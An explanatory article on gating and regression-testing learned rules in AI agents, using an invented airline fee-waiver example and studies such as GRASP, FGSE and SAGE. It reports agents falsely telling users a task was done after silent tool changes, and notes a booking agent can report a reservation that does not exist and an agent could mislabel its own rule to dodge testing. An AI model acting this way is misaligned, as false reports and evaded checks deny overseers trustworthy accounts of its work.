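# Regression testing and gated activation of learned rules in deployed AI agents

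## What is a learned rule, and what does it mean to gate one?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a database, a browser or a shell. Many agents write notes about finished work and read them later. A learned rule is a note that gives the agent a standing instruction. It comes from the agent's past work, or from feedback on that work, and it changes the agent's later behaviour without changing the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. Researchers and vendors also call it a skill, a lesson, an insight or a playbook entry.

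A gate is a check that a change must pass before it can take effect. Software teams routinely gate new code, and teams that build agents usually test new prompts and models too. Learned rules have mostly had no gate. Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) say in *When Self-Evolution Backfires* that earlier systems usually store whatever lesson the agent writes and apply it at the next step.

### What an agent's behaviour depends on

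A language model acts on its context, the text it reads before it acts, which consists of instructions, rules, retrieved notes and the task so far. In *AgentAssay*, a framework for testing agents, Bhardwaj (2026) defines an agent by four parts: the prompt, the tools, the model, and the orchestration logic, which is the ordinary code that calls the model and runs the tools. A change to any of the four can change what the agent does.

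Text that the agent has stored from past work is missing from that list. Learned rules end up beside the prompt in the context, but they are worth listing separately because an engineer edits a prompt deliberately and knows when it changed, while an agent can add to its notes after any task. Two copies of an agent with the same prompt, tools, model and code may then treat the same customer differently because one has an extra week of notes.

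Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps such notes by default. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the agent records build commands, debugging insights and workflow habits as it works, and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of these notes load at the start of every session. They load as context, which the model usually follows but is not forced to. Anthropic also warns that if two user-written rules contradict each other, the model may pick one arbitrarily. So an instruction in the context may not work in the case it was written for, and it can also affect cases its writer never considered.

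### From a finished task to a rule

An invented airline has a service agent that can look up bookings, move passengers to other flights, and charge or waive a $150 change fee. The airline's policy allows a waiver only when a close relative has died or is in hospital. A customer writes that her father is in intensive care and she has to fly on Tuesday instead of Friday. The agent moves the booking and waives the fee, and she gives the conversation five stars.

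The conversation produces a transcript, also called a trajectory, which is the full record of messages, tool calls and results. The system gives the transcript and the rating to a language model, often the same one that did the work, and asks for lessons. The model writes "waive the change fee when the customer reports an emergency". The system saves this sentence in the rule library, the set of learned rules that the agent can load. A week later, another customer mentions an emergency. The system either loads the whole library or searches it for entries that resemble the new request, which adds the rule to the agent's context. The agent waives the fee. The system can then draw new lessons from the transcript of this second conversation.

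The model lost important details when it reduced the transcript to a sentence. The transcript mentioned a father and an intensive care unit, but the sentence kept only "emergency". *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes the general problem, which is that a rule that succeeds in one task may depend on conditions that are absent from another. The five-star rating is also weak evidence for the rule, because a customer who saves $150 without a good reason is likely to be satisfied too.

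| Customer's request | What policy requires | Likely effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Brother has died, wants a later flight | Waive the fee | Helps, if the agent used to hesitate or charge |
| Mother in hospital, writes only "family emergency" at first | Ask, then waive | Helps, though the agent may stop asking |
| "Emergency board meeting", wants an earlier flight | Charge the fee | Breaks: the agent waives it |
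| Car broke down on the way to the airport | Charge the fee | Breaks: the agent waives it |
| Asks what would happen in an emergency | Explain the policy, change nothing | May break: the agent promises a waiver |

The last three rows are boundary cases, which resemble the rule's intended use but where the rule should not apply. They are easy to overlook when writing a rule because the transcript it is based on contains none of them.

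A more careful format would have made the gap easier to see. *GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026), a method for improving agents through tested rules, gives each skill a trigger condition, a behavioural rule, a contrastive example and, where the agent must submit data in a fixed form, a verification step. In this format, the airline's rule would need a trigger (the customer asks to change a flight and reports that a close relative has died or is in hospital), a behavioural rule (waive the fee), a contrastive example (charge the fee for an emergency board meeting) and a verification step (read the booking back and confirm a fee of zero). This narrower version could still be wrong, but a tester can see when the rule should and shouldn't apply, which the one-line version leaves open.

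### Facts, records and rules

The airline's agent may also have stored a fact about one person, such as "this customer prefers an aisle seat". If that fact is false, one person gets the wrong seat, whereas a bad fee rule affects every customer whose message contains the word that triggers it.

Researchers borrow terms from psychology for these differences. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, distinguish semantic memory (knowledge about the world), procedural memory (rules and procedures) and episodic memory (records of particular tasks). In practice, these terms do little to separate knowledge from instructions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) classifies the lesson "always check for empty inputs" as semantic memory on the grounds that it is general knowledge, although it is plainly an instruction. The seat preference also becomes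 an instruction once the agent uses it to buy aisle seats with the customer's card.

A record of a past task can work like a rule even if it contains no written lesson. Xiong and colleagues studied three agents, which answered questions about health records, planned driving routes and classified network attacks. When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output tended to resemble the stored output, including its mistakes. The health-records agent answered 16.9% of questions correctly with a fixed memory of 100 records, 13.0% when it stored every run, and 38.9% when it stored only the runs whose answers matched the known correct ones. An airline that bans written lessons but keeps every old transcript would therefore still have transcripts to gate.

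Turning records into rules seems to add its own risk. Wang and colleagues compared agents that stored trajectories with agents that stored rules and summaries inferred from them, across three benchmarks and three models. The agents that stored rules and summaries succeeded less often in seven of the nine combinations, though some of the gaps were small.

For testing, the number of cases a note can affect matters more than what the note is called. It makes sense to treat a note as a rule if it can change the outcome of many cases that someone could score. Running a full set of tests for every seat preference would probably take more work than it saves.

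### Where the practice began

Three research systems from 2023 established the practice of storing lessons, but none tested a new lesson on other tasks before using it.

In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent wrote a short reflection after a failed attempt and read it on the next attempt at the same task. Its memory usually held one to three reflections. An agent with this memory completed 130 of 134 household tasks in a text-based simulator. A bad reflection did limited harm because it applied to only one task and the next attempt tested it.

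*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) carried lessons from one task to another. A language model compares failed and successful runs and edits a shared list of insights. It can add an insight, rewrite it, or vote it up or down. A new insight starts with a count of two, and the system deletes it when the count reaches zero. The full list goes into the prompt for every later task. Zhao and colleagues tested the finished agent on held-out cases, which nobody had used to write or tune the rules. It succeeded on 59% of the household tasks, against 40% for an agent without the learned material. That result covers the insights and the retrieved examples together, and it would not reveal one harmful insight among several good ones.

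*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that plays the video game Minecraft and stores its skills as program code. A skill entered the library only after a second copy of GPT-4 judged that the program had achieved its task. For each new task, the system retrieved the five most relevant skills. Shang and colleagues point out that this check confirms that a skill completes its own task, but not whether it makes other tasks worse. The airline's fee rule would easily pass the same kind of check, since the grieving customer did get her flight.

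Later work has cast doubt on the assumption that agents diagnose themselves correctly. *Honest Lying* (2026) describes agents that store false explanations of their own failures and keep acting on them. The problem is worse in a rule library like ExpeL's, where a false rule with two approving votes becomes entrenched and then applies to every task.

### Regression testing, and why agents make it harder

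Regression testing means rerunning old tests after a change. Suppose a programmer at the airline corrects how the fare calculator rounds Japanese yen. The programmer reruns the existing tests, and a test for child fares that passed yesterday fails today. A case that the system handled correctly before a change and handles wrongly after it is called a regression. The calculator always returns the same output for the same input, so one failing test is enough to show a regression, and the programmer repairs the code before release.

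For an agent, the set of old tests is an evaluation suite, a fixed collection of tasks with a way of scoring each one. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes suites that measure new abilities, where a low pass rate is normal at first, from regression suites, where the agent should pass nearly everything. It also distinguishes what an agent reports from what it has done, since a booking agent can report that it booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. A verifier is a program that checks the resulting state, such as that database record, to determine whether the agent did the task correctly. For the change fee, a verifier would compare the charge on the booking with the charge that policy requires.

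Such a suite can catch faults in text as well as in code. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI*, a course page on automated checks for proposed changes, describes an insurer whose instruction file tells a coding agent not to log the contents of requests and responses. Someone shortens the file and drops that line, which looks redundant because other safeguards keep tagged personal data out of the logs. When the suite runs, the agent logs a whole response, including an untagged free-text field with a customer's phone number, so one of five checks fails and the change cannot merge. Adding a sentence to the file could also cause a regression.

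Agents are harder to test than fare calculators, mainly because their output varies. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) note in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that the same test can pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the system. Several answers may also be acceptable, so it is hard to specify the expected answer in advance. An early misreading can affect dozens of later steps before any error is visible.

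This variation alone can make a working agent look broken. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts, which will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). Bhardwaj therefore defines a regression as p_new < p_base − δ, where p_base and p_new are the success rates before and after the change, and δ is the smallest drop worth caring about. A test can end in pass, fail or inconclusive, which means there were too few runs to tell. If the airline's agent charged the board-meeting customer correctly in 95% of runs before the fee rule and 70% afterwards, it has clearly got worse, but a single run of the test would still pass 70% of the time.

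Another response is to judge groups of related cases together. *CASPER* (2026) does this, building on the argument that one failed case is weak evidence about a language model, while an average over the whole suite hides too much. The airline would judge all its work emergencies as one group, including the board meeting.

### From candidate to active to retired

Shang and colleagues write the growth of a rule library as a short formula, which in words is:

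new library = old library + G(newly written rules)

G is whatever determines which new rules the system accepts. Without a gate, G accepts every rule. Gating a learned rule means replacing that G with a test.

A rule therefore passes through stages. A newly written rule is a candidate, which the system stores but which does not affect behaviour. The team or an automated process then runs the agent with and without the candidate on held-out cases. The intensive-care conversation cannot be the test, because the rule was written from it and will handle it well. The gate compares the cases the rule fixes with those it breaks, and applies a regression budget, which is the number or rate of new regressions allowed. If the candidate passes, it is promoted to an active rule and the system loads it into the agent's context. Shang and colleagues use more stages. Their "Cold" skills are invisible to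 the agent, "Warm" skills have passed individual checks, and only "Hot" skills, which also improve results in combination, reach the context.

When tested at such a gate, the airline's rule would fix some bereavement cases but break the board meeting and car breakdown cases. If the gate allows no regressions, the rule stays a candidate until someone narrows it. The rule would still pass if the test suite contained no work emergencies.

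Active rules also go out of date. The airline may change its policy, or a new model may handle bereavements well without the rule. Zhao's *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* describes how Bugbot, Cursor's code-review product, disables active rules that draw consistently negative feedback. A team can retire a rule by deleting its entry or by rollback, which returns the agent or its whole rule library to an earlier state. Rollback works only if someone kept the earlier version, and it does not recover the fees that the agent waived while the rule was active.

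## Should learned rules face the same tests as other changes?

A Claude Code user can give the agent a standing instruction in two ways. If she types "always use pnpm, not npm" (both install code packages), the agent saves this to its own notes, according to Anthropic's documentation. If she asks the agent to add the instruction to CLAUDE.md, it goes into that file, which holds the instructions people write for the agent. Both load at the start of the next session. But a team that follows Anthropic's testing advice would run its evaluation suite after the change to CLAUDE.md and not after the change to the notes.

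The argument for equal treatment is that there is no good reason for this difference. Teams test edits to the text in a model's context because a small edit can break cases that used to work. A learned rule is such an edit, so it needs the same test whether a person or the agent wrote it. The airline's agent wrote "waive the change fee when the customer reports an emergency" after one conversation and was following it a week later. If a manager had typed the same sentence into the agent's prompt, a careful team would have tested the new prompt before release.

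### Does it matter who wrote the line?

A model receives text and no record of who typed it. *Decision Context* (2026), a design for agent memory, treats memory as one source of that text. If the same words appear in the same place, the model's input is identical, and so is the probability of each output. A system can still treat two copies of a sentence differently by labelling them or putting them in different places.

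Labelling a proposal as a model's own seems to have little effect on how the model judges it. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) presented models with proposed answers labelled as either their own or another assistant's. The models rated answers labelled as their own about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale, and they corrected every wrong answer under both labels. This is only indirect evidence about learned rules, because the study tested answers rather than standing instructions.

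Where a rule appears in the prompt matters much more. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) compared placing an identical block of rules in the system prompt, which holds the operator's instructions, and in the user's message. Moving it to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 percentage points in one model and lowered it by 8.7 in another. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in *Experience Rot*, where agents used a calendar, a task list and a mail client until one detail changed without notice, such as the field "attendees" being renamed "guests". Agents with experience of the old version succeeded on 46% of the next tasks, although the documentation described the new version. Adding an instruction to the system prompt to check the documentation first lowered the success rate to 29%, while putting the same instruction at the end of the user's request raised it to 99%.

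So the premise holds only when the rule has the same wording and appears in the same place. If the airline's library retrieves a rule and adds it next to the customer's message, the team has to test it there, because a good result with the rule in the system prompt might not carry over.

A team that tests neat, hand-written examples of learned rules may get better results than its agent's real rules would give. Xu and colleagues repeated their experiment with work histories they had written themselves. When the history included a step that read back the stored result, agents succeeded on 88% of tasks after the change, because most of them copied that step. Without it, they succeeded on 58%.

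The results below do not show that an agent's own rules are good enough on average to skip the test. In *SkillsBench* (2026), one agent session wrote skills and a fresh session used them. The success rate was 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points lower than with no skills, while curated skills raised it by 18.2 to 24.8 points. *SkillAxe* (Gautam, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2026) reports no measurable gain from model-written skills on the same benchmark, and *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) found no significant gain across 56 data-science tasks. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), self-created skills helped, but less than human-written ones.

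Machine-written rules can also beat human-written ones. *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that generates coding rules and selects among them by evaluation. In one setting, a small model passed 46% of tasks with the evolved rules and 31% with human-written rules. But the evolved rules had already been tested, so the result supports testing learned rules rather than exempting them.

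### How two sentences made Claude Code worse

The argument also assumes that a short, sensible instruction can do real damage. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes such a case. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so before its release engineers instructed it, in Claude Code's system prompt, to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to keep final responses to 100 words or fewer "unless the task requires more detail". They tested the change for several weeks, saw no regressions in the evaluations they ran, and shipped it with the new model on April 16.

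Users had been complaining about Claude Code since early March. While investigating, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed that the limit caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the limit on April 20, four days after releasing it.

The limit can't explain most of the complaints, which began about six weeks before it shipped. Anthropic traced those to a lower default setting for how long the model reasons and a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning. It also reports that the limit caused harm "in combination with other prompt changes", so the same two sentences might have been harmless in a different prompt.

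Anthropic then said it would run a broad suite of tests for each model on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and keep removing lines to measure their effects. Changes meant for one model should apply only to that model. Any change that might make the agent less capable would get a longer trial, a broader suite of tests and a gradual release. More of the company's staff would use the same version as the public.

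People wrote this limit, rather than an agent learning it, and it passed its tests. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* attributes the failure to detect the drop to a test suite that was too narrow. Learned rules carry the same risks, because two reasonable sentences can make a strong model worse at its main job, and passing a suite means little if the suite lacks the right cases.

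Testing learned rules could still be useful even though weeks of testing missed the problem, because Anthropic found it through testing once it used enough evaluations. The engineers could also remove one line at a time to see which one to withdraw. That search gets harder if an agent keeps adding its own lines.

### Which changes trigger a test run?

Anthropic's course page on automated checks recommends running the suite on a schedule and after any change to CLAUDE.md, skills or hooks. A skill is a folder of instructions the agent loads when a task needs it, and a hook is a script that runs automatically at set points in the agent's work. The page's reason is that this configuration steers the agent and "deserves the regression testing that code gets". The same reasoning applies to notes the agent writes for itself, but the page's procedure doesn't cover them.

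In the course's sample setup, the test suite runs when someone proposes a change to CLAUDE.md, the project's .claude folder or the tests. By default, Claude Code keeps its own notes in the user's home directory, outside the shared project, so saving a note doesn't start the suite. The suite also runs at 2 a.m. every night, but on a fresh copy of the project that doesn't contain the notes. Users can browse, edit and delete their notes, but the documentation describes no step for testing them.

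Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a longer guide that includes the course's advice, does cover some lessons. When the agent makes the same mistake twice, the correction goes into CLAUDE.md, colleagues review that change like code, and the suite runs. But after an incident, the agent can write its findings to a "lessons file" for future investigations. That file isn't on the list of triggers, so changing it would start the suite only if the team kept it in one of the listed places.

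*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) gives a different list. Zhou wrote the framework with healthcare and clinical research in mind and applied it to an assistant that answers questions about a research platform. A fixed regression suite runs after a change of model or provider, a change to prompt templates or to the ranking of retrieved documents, or a major update to the documents themselves. The framework doesn't mention rules that an agent writes. A team could count its rule library as part of the documents, but adding a one-sentence rule would hardly be a major update. Zhou acknowledges that the framework lacks an empirical evaluation across organisations.

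| Change | Anthropic's course | Zhou's framework |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Run the suite | Run the suite |
| Prompt or instruction file | Run the suite | Run the suite |
| Skills and hooks | Run the suite | Not named |
| Ranking of retrieved documents | Not named | Run the suite |
| Document collection | Not named | Run the suite after major updates |
| Notes the agent writes for itself | Not named | Not named |

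Work on learning agents fills this gap. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes keeping an update from showing that it improves later decisions, and recommends that independent checks decide which updates an agent adopts. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) recommends human approval and a regression check before a new lesson takes effect.

Neither list includes changes in the agent's tools, which can make a correct rule harmful without anyone editing it. After a silent change in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, new agents succeeded on 88% to 100% of tasks when the documentation was complete. Agents with outdated experience succeeded on 26% to 49%, and in 347 of their 348 failed runs they told the user the task was done. A team that retests rules only when their text changes would miss this kind of failure.

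### The case for lighter tests

Testing every note would be expensive. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi ran 30 short agent sessions for about $3.55, or 12 cents each. Anthropic's course suggests a suite of 20 to 50 tasks. Running 50 tasks five times each, with and without a new rule, takes 500 sessions and would cost about $59 at that price. That is cheap for a prompt change that will last for months. But if 100 developers' agents each write ten notes a day, testing them all would cost roughly $59,000 a day, and more if the tasks were longer.

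Waiting for a test can also do harm, because the agent keeps making the mistake in the meantime. If the airline's agent had been reading customers' full card numbers back to them, a rule against this should take effect quickly. Software teams face the same choice with urgent fixes, and can run a small test before release and the full suite soon afterwards.

Many notes are also personal. Claude Code records a user's role, working preferences and current deadlines, and a shared test suite has no right answer for whether someone likes short replies. But a preference can also affect the agent's work. The pnpm note changes which command the agent runs throughout a project, and Anthropic's length limit, a preference for brevity, turned out to affect coding.

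Teams can reduce the amount of testing without giving it up. Anthropic's course allows for teams that run the suite on a schedule instead of after every change. One nightly run could cover all of that day's notes. But a failed run doesn't show which note caused the failure, and if the notes are already active, users work with untested rules for up to a day. An agent can also write fewer notes. *Decision Context* recommends learning only from failures and corrections, because a rule that appears in a case it doesn't fit can make the agent do worse than it would with no memory.

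### Can human review replace the test?

A separate test may seem unnecessary if a person reads and approves each rule. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Ghalaty, 2026) describes a team that worked largely this way on a platform of more than 35 microservices, the separate programs that make up one large system. When an engineer accepted a reviewer's comment about the agent's code and the mistake seemed likely to recur, the engineer added a rule to a shared instruction file, which the agent read at the start of every session. Over four weeks, the file grew from 5 behavioural rules to 18. Seven of these came from human reviewers, and the rest came from automated reviewers, production errors and the team's own analysis.

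Aggarwal and Ghalaty then tracked nine kinds of mistake that the rules were meant to prevent, and none recurred in 74 "session-exposures". They counted the sessions that came after each rule and added up the nine counts, so later sessions were counted up to nine times each. The study covered only 11 sessions, and only four were mainly for writing code. The others included code reviews and incident investigations, where the agent may have had little chance to make some of these mistakes.

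At the start of each session, the system also checks automatically that its files have the required sections and fields, that knowledge documents carry dates, and that the scripts the files rely on exist. These checks cover only format and don't run the agent on a task. Aggarwal and Ghalaty argue that this validation lets the rule set grow safely, but their own example shows the limits of a format check. One rule required the agent to dispose of every object of a certain type after use. Another barred it from disposing of web clients managed by a shared factory, which are objects of that type. The team discovered the contradiction during a code review. The first rule was too broad in the same way as the airline's fee rule.

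The absence of repeated mistakes also doesn't show that the rules prevented them. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi took five past failures from a personal repository and replayed the original tasks with and without the fix that had followed each failure. The agent finished four of the tasks, and in three of those the failure didn't occur even without the fix. Each version had only three runs, and two of the three cases didn't properly test whether the fix was still needed. Still, a team that only ran the agent with the fixes might have credited them with all three results.

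Harm elsewhere is even harder to rule out. Aggarwal and Ghalaty counted only the mistakes that the rules targeted. If a rule about web clients had made the agent worse at database queries, their count would still have been zero. They also found that only 14% of the review comments on 36 code changes concerned style or mechanical errors, but they give no figure from before the rules. To detect harm, they would have needed to run the agent on the same tasks without the rules. They acknowledge they had no control group and propose such a comparison as future work.

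Human approval didn't prevent side effects in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository either. Agents there needed explicit permission to edit any rule, skill or check, but a script meant to block dangerous commands also blocked a harmless edit that quoted one, and a background program meant to keep files up to date caused conflicts while agents were working. Both fixes were code, whose effects are usually easier to predict than those of an instruction to a language model.

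Human review is still useful. Someone who knows the airline's policy would probably notice that "emergency" is too vague, even if no test case involves a board meeting. But although a reviewer can judge whether a rule is right, they would struggle to predict how a model will apply it across hundreds of other requests.

### Testing in proportion to risk

These objections justify testing some changes less than others, but they don't depend on who wrote the change. An engineer's small edit to a greeting doesn't need a full suite either. Zhou suggests tiers, in which a new model provider triggers full regression and adversarial testing while a minor prompt edit might need only part of the suite. A team can apply the same tiers to learned rules, based on how many cases a rule can affect and how serious a mistake would be.

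At the airline, the seat preference could take effect without running the test suite. The fee rule can lose the airline money on many bookings, so it needs testing on the full set of fee cases, including the boundary cases, just as it would if a manager had written it. The agent shouldn't decide which tier its own rule belongs to, since it could then avoid the full test by calling the fee rule a preference.

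The pnpm note falls between the two. It is a personal preference, but it could break the project's build, so a sensible test would be to build the project once with pnpm before the note takes effect.

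## How does a gate test one proposed rule?

One build is enough to test the pnpm note, but the airline's fee rule needs many test cases, because it helps some customers and gives others a waiver they shouldn't get.

Some systems check new rules without running the agent. *FilingLoop* (2026) describes agents that review company filings and rewrite their own skills. Before a new version takes effect, the system checks its format and rejects it if it contains company names or long passages copied from reference answers. The system doesn't try the new version on held-out cases or replay finished ones, so the airline's fee rule would pass these checks.

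Condensing lessons from single tasks into general ones can widen a rule or drop a constraint, and reading the resulting rule closely won't reliably reveal the change. *SkillGLoW* (2026), a method that condenses lessons in this way, therefore admits a lesson only after measured runs.

Two gates published in 2026, GRASP and FGSE, test proposed rules properly. GRASP counts how many cases a rule fixes and how many it breaks among tasks the agent has already encountered. FGSE also looks for cases where the rule should not apply.

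### GRASP: counting fixes and regressions

GRASP, by Moll and colleagues, starts with an empty rule library and has the agent work through tasks in batches of 48. After each batch, a language model labels every failed run with the mistake that caused it. The label has to suggest a fix, so if the agent forgot to filter records by date, the label is "date_filter_omitted" rather than "wrong_answer". The system groups the failures by label, and the model proposes up to four edits to the library, starting with the largest group. Each edit adds, changes or removes one rule.

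The gate then picks 36 tasks that the agent finished earlier, 18 that it failed and 18 that it solved. None come from the batch that prompted the edits.

The old results for these 36 tasks may be out of date. The library may have changed since, and the agent's output varies anyway. The gate therefore reruns all 36 with the current library to get a fresh baseline. F₀ is the number of old failures that now pass, and R₀ is the number of old successes that now fail. It runs the same tasks with each proposed edit c, which gives F(c) and R(c), and accepts the edit only if both of these hold:

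(F(c) − F₀) − (R(c) − R₀) > 0

R(c) ≤ R₀

The first line requires a net gain over the current library. The second is the regression budget, which applies no matter how many cases the rule fixes.

Suppose the airline tests two versions of its fee rule on 36 old conversations. The counts are invented.

| Library | Old failures that now pass | Old successes that now fail | Net gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
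| Current rules only | 2 | 1 | | Baseline |
| Plus "waive the fee if a close relative has died or is in hospital" | 7 | 1 | (7 − 2) − (1 − 1) = 5 | Accept |
| Plus "waive the fee when the customer reports an emergency" | 9 | 2 | (9 − 2) − (2 − 1) = 6 | Reject |

The broad rule has the larger net gain, perhaps because it also helps customers who write only "family emergency". The gate still rejects it because one more customer who should have paid now gets a waiver. A gate based only on the average would have chosen the broad rule.

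If several edits pass, the gate applies the one with the highest score. A regression in which the agent sends a malformed command counts twice in that score but once against the budget.

The budget compares totals, not individual cases, so it can miss a new failure. Suppose the one failure at baseline was the customer with the board meeting. The narrow rule might fix that case but break the one with the broken-down car. Both totals are 1, so the gate counts no new regression, even though the agent now mishandles a case it handled correctly at baseline. The budget also covers only the 18 old successes. If an old failure passes at baseline but fails again under the new rule, it reduces the net gain but doesn't count against the budget.

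### How much of the improvement comes from the gate?

Moll and colleagues tested GRASP mainly on MedAgentBench, in which an agent looks up patients, checks medication orders and writes new entries on a simulated hospital-records server. The answer or entry has to match the expected one exactly. The agent learned by working through 96 tasks five times, so although the proposed rule did not come from the gate's 36 cases, earlier rules in the library may have. The main results use 64 separate tasks of the same eight types, plus 60 tasks of two types the agent had never seen.

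With gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the success rate on the familiar task types rose from 40.6% without rules to 88.8% with GRASP. The best of five other learning methods reached 67.8%. Four other models gained between 17.2 and 40.3 percentage points. On the two new task types, gpt-oss-120b's success rate rose from 8.7% to 56.3%.

To find out which parts of GRASP mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time.

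| Version of GRASP (gpt-oss-120b) | Familiar tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full version | 88.8% |
| No regression budget | 81.8% |
| Tests edits on old failures only | 80.2% |
| Can add rules but not change or remove them | 80.2% |
| Runs the tests, but the model picks an edit without the scores | 70.8% |
| Runs the tests, but picks an edit at random | 67.2% |
| No gate, up to four edits per batch | 63.5% |
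| No gate, one edit per batch | 40.1% |
| No rules at all | 40.6% |

Removing the gate hurt performance far more than removing any other part. With four edits per batch, untested rules raised success by 23 points, and the gate appears to have roughly doubled that gain. With one edit per batch, the gate made a larger difference, raising success from 40.1% to 73.4%, though results with the gate varied widely between training runs. Only the one-edit version supports Moll and colleagues' conclusion that writing rules without validating them is no better than having no rules.

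The improvement comes from acting on the test results rather than from the gate's extra model calls. The two versions that ran every test but ignored the scores made as many model calls as the full version, yet did little better than having no gate.

The evidence for the regression budget is weaker. Removing it lowered the score by 7 points, or four or five tasks out of 64. The researchers trained each reduced version only three times, and the full version's results had a standard deviation of 5.8 points. The version that ignored old successes scored 8.6 points lower, but its results varied even more.

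Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, provide separate evidence that limiting regressions helps. They first used a gate that accepted any edit to an agent's skill document if it raised the average score. Across five benchmarks and four models, the accepted edits broke 2.4% to 45.6% of the cases the agent had been solving. Their replacement gate compares the old and new documents on each case, so it detects regressions that GRASP's totals can miss. It also limits the share of solved cases that an edit may break and requires the gains to pass a statistical test. With this gate, accepted edits broke 0% to 5.1% of solved cases.

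Final scores matter more than avoiding regressions, because a gate that rejected every rule would cause none. The scores were higher in all 20 combinations of benchmark and model, by an average of 8.7 points. Comparing case by case, without the statistical test, accounted for 6.2 of those points.

An airline might want a regression budget even if it didn't raise average performance. Customers whom the agent used to treat correctly will complain if it starts making mistakes, even if it now handles bereavement cases better.

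GRASP's gate was strict, accepting 16% of proposed edits and rejecting every proposal in 36% of batches. On average, 1.3 of four proposals stayed within the regression budget. So about two-thirds of the rules the model wrote in response to real failures did worse than the current library on the old successes, at least in that one round of tests.

### Where GRASP's gate helped less

A gate can only choose among the rules it receives. Moll and colleagues added their gate to the five other learning methods, including ExpeL, the system with the shared list of insights. When the gate tested one proposal at a time, every method improved on familiar task types, by 1.6 to 15.0 points, but the average change on new task types was −0.1 points. The methods still scored lower than GRASP when each had four proposals to choose from, as GRASP does. None got above 62.2% on familiar types or 26.1% on new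 ones.

The researchers argue that the gate needs a small library whose rules the system can change and remove. ExpeL doesn't fit this explanation well. It keeps at most 20 rules and can edit and delete them, but with the gate and four proposals it reached only 55.9% on familiar task types and 13.3% on new ones. GRASP still solved 80.2% of familiar tasks when it could only add rules.

The rules' content may matter more. GRASP ended with about five rules, each about 1,100 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), with triggers and worked examples. ExpeL's 20 rules averaged about 60 tokens. ExpeL's four proposals were also often alike, so the gate had little to choose from.

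GRASP's gains also varied by type of task. Outside medicine, it raised success from 23.3% to 51.7% on household tasks in a text simulator, from 20.7% to 41.3% on a shopping site and from 65.6% to 70.6% on database questions. On operating-system tasks, the gain from 48.6% to 49.5% was smaller than the variation between training runs.

In the household simulator, the agent kept putting objects away before cleaning them, and one rule could correct this in many tasks. The operating-system tasks were open-ended, so a lesson from one rarely applied to another. The airline's fee requests are more like the household tasks, because the same kinds of request recur and each charge can be checked against the booking database.

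Some failures aren't due to a missing rule. On a newer version of MedAgentBench, GPT-4.1 solved 70.5% of tasks without rules and 70.3% with GRASP. Its most common problem was running out of its eight permitted actions while paging through search results, and it didn't learn to avoid this with any of the methods.

A pass also applies only to the model and tools used in the test. gpt-oss-120b did better on new task types with a library that GPT-5.4 had written and tested than with its own library (77.8% against 56.3%), but worse on familiar ones (76.0% against 88.8%). On another hospital-records benchmark, where the agent calls its tools in a different format, three libraries from elsewhere each lowered the success rate, from 51.5% to between 45.7% and 48.3%. A team that changes its model or tools should therefore put its active rules through the gate again.

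For each decision, GRASP runs 36 tasks with the current library and again with each of an average of 3.68 proposed edits, or about 168 test runs in total. A run averages 2.44 model calls, so testing takes 411 calls per batch of 48 tasks. At the 12 cents per session that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi paid, this would cost about $20 per batch. The agent later saves on context, because GRASP's finished library takes up 5,600 tokens, while four of the other methods ended with between 34,500 and 53,100.

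### FGSE: testing where a rule should not apply

GRASP draws its tests from tasks the agent has already done, which may not include a work emergency. Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution (FGSE) is meant to avoid this gap by building tests specifically for each rule.

Its designers, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, first carried out an exploratory study of untested lessons. An agent wrote a free-form lesson after each task, and the researchers measured how the lesson changed its scores on four groups of cases:

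- the original task and slight variations of it
- tasks that needed the same behaviour in a different setting
- boundary cases
- tasks that the agent had already solved

Many lessons helped in the different settings but hurt performance in the boundary cases. Broad lessons without stated conditions did more harm than specific ones, both in boundary cases and on solved tasks. Errors built up as the agent stored more lessons, especially when it kept every lesson that improved the task it came from.

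FGSE therefore requires every proposed rule to have four parts. For the airline they might be:

- **Precondition:** the customer asks to change a flight and reports that a close relative has died or is in hospital.
- **Behaviour:** waive the change fee.
- **Expected effect:** the booking shows a change fee of $0.
- **Verifier:** a program that reads the fee from the booking database.

The gate applies the rule temporarily and runs 40 tests. Eight are cases where the rule should help, sixteen are meant to expose a rule that is too broad, and sixteen are tasks the agent already solves. The system finds these cases in its archive, creates them by varying the original task, or has a language model write them. It discards any that the verifier can't score.

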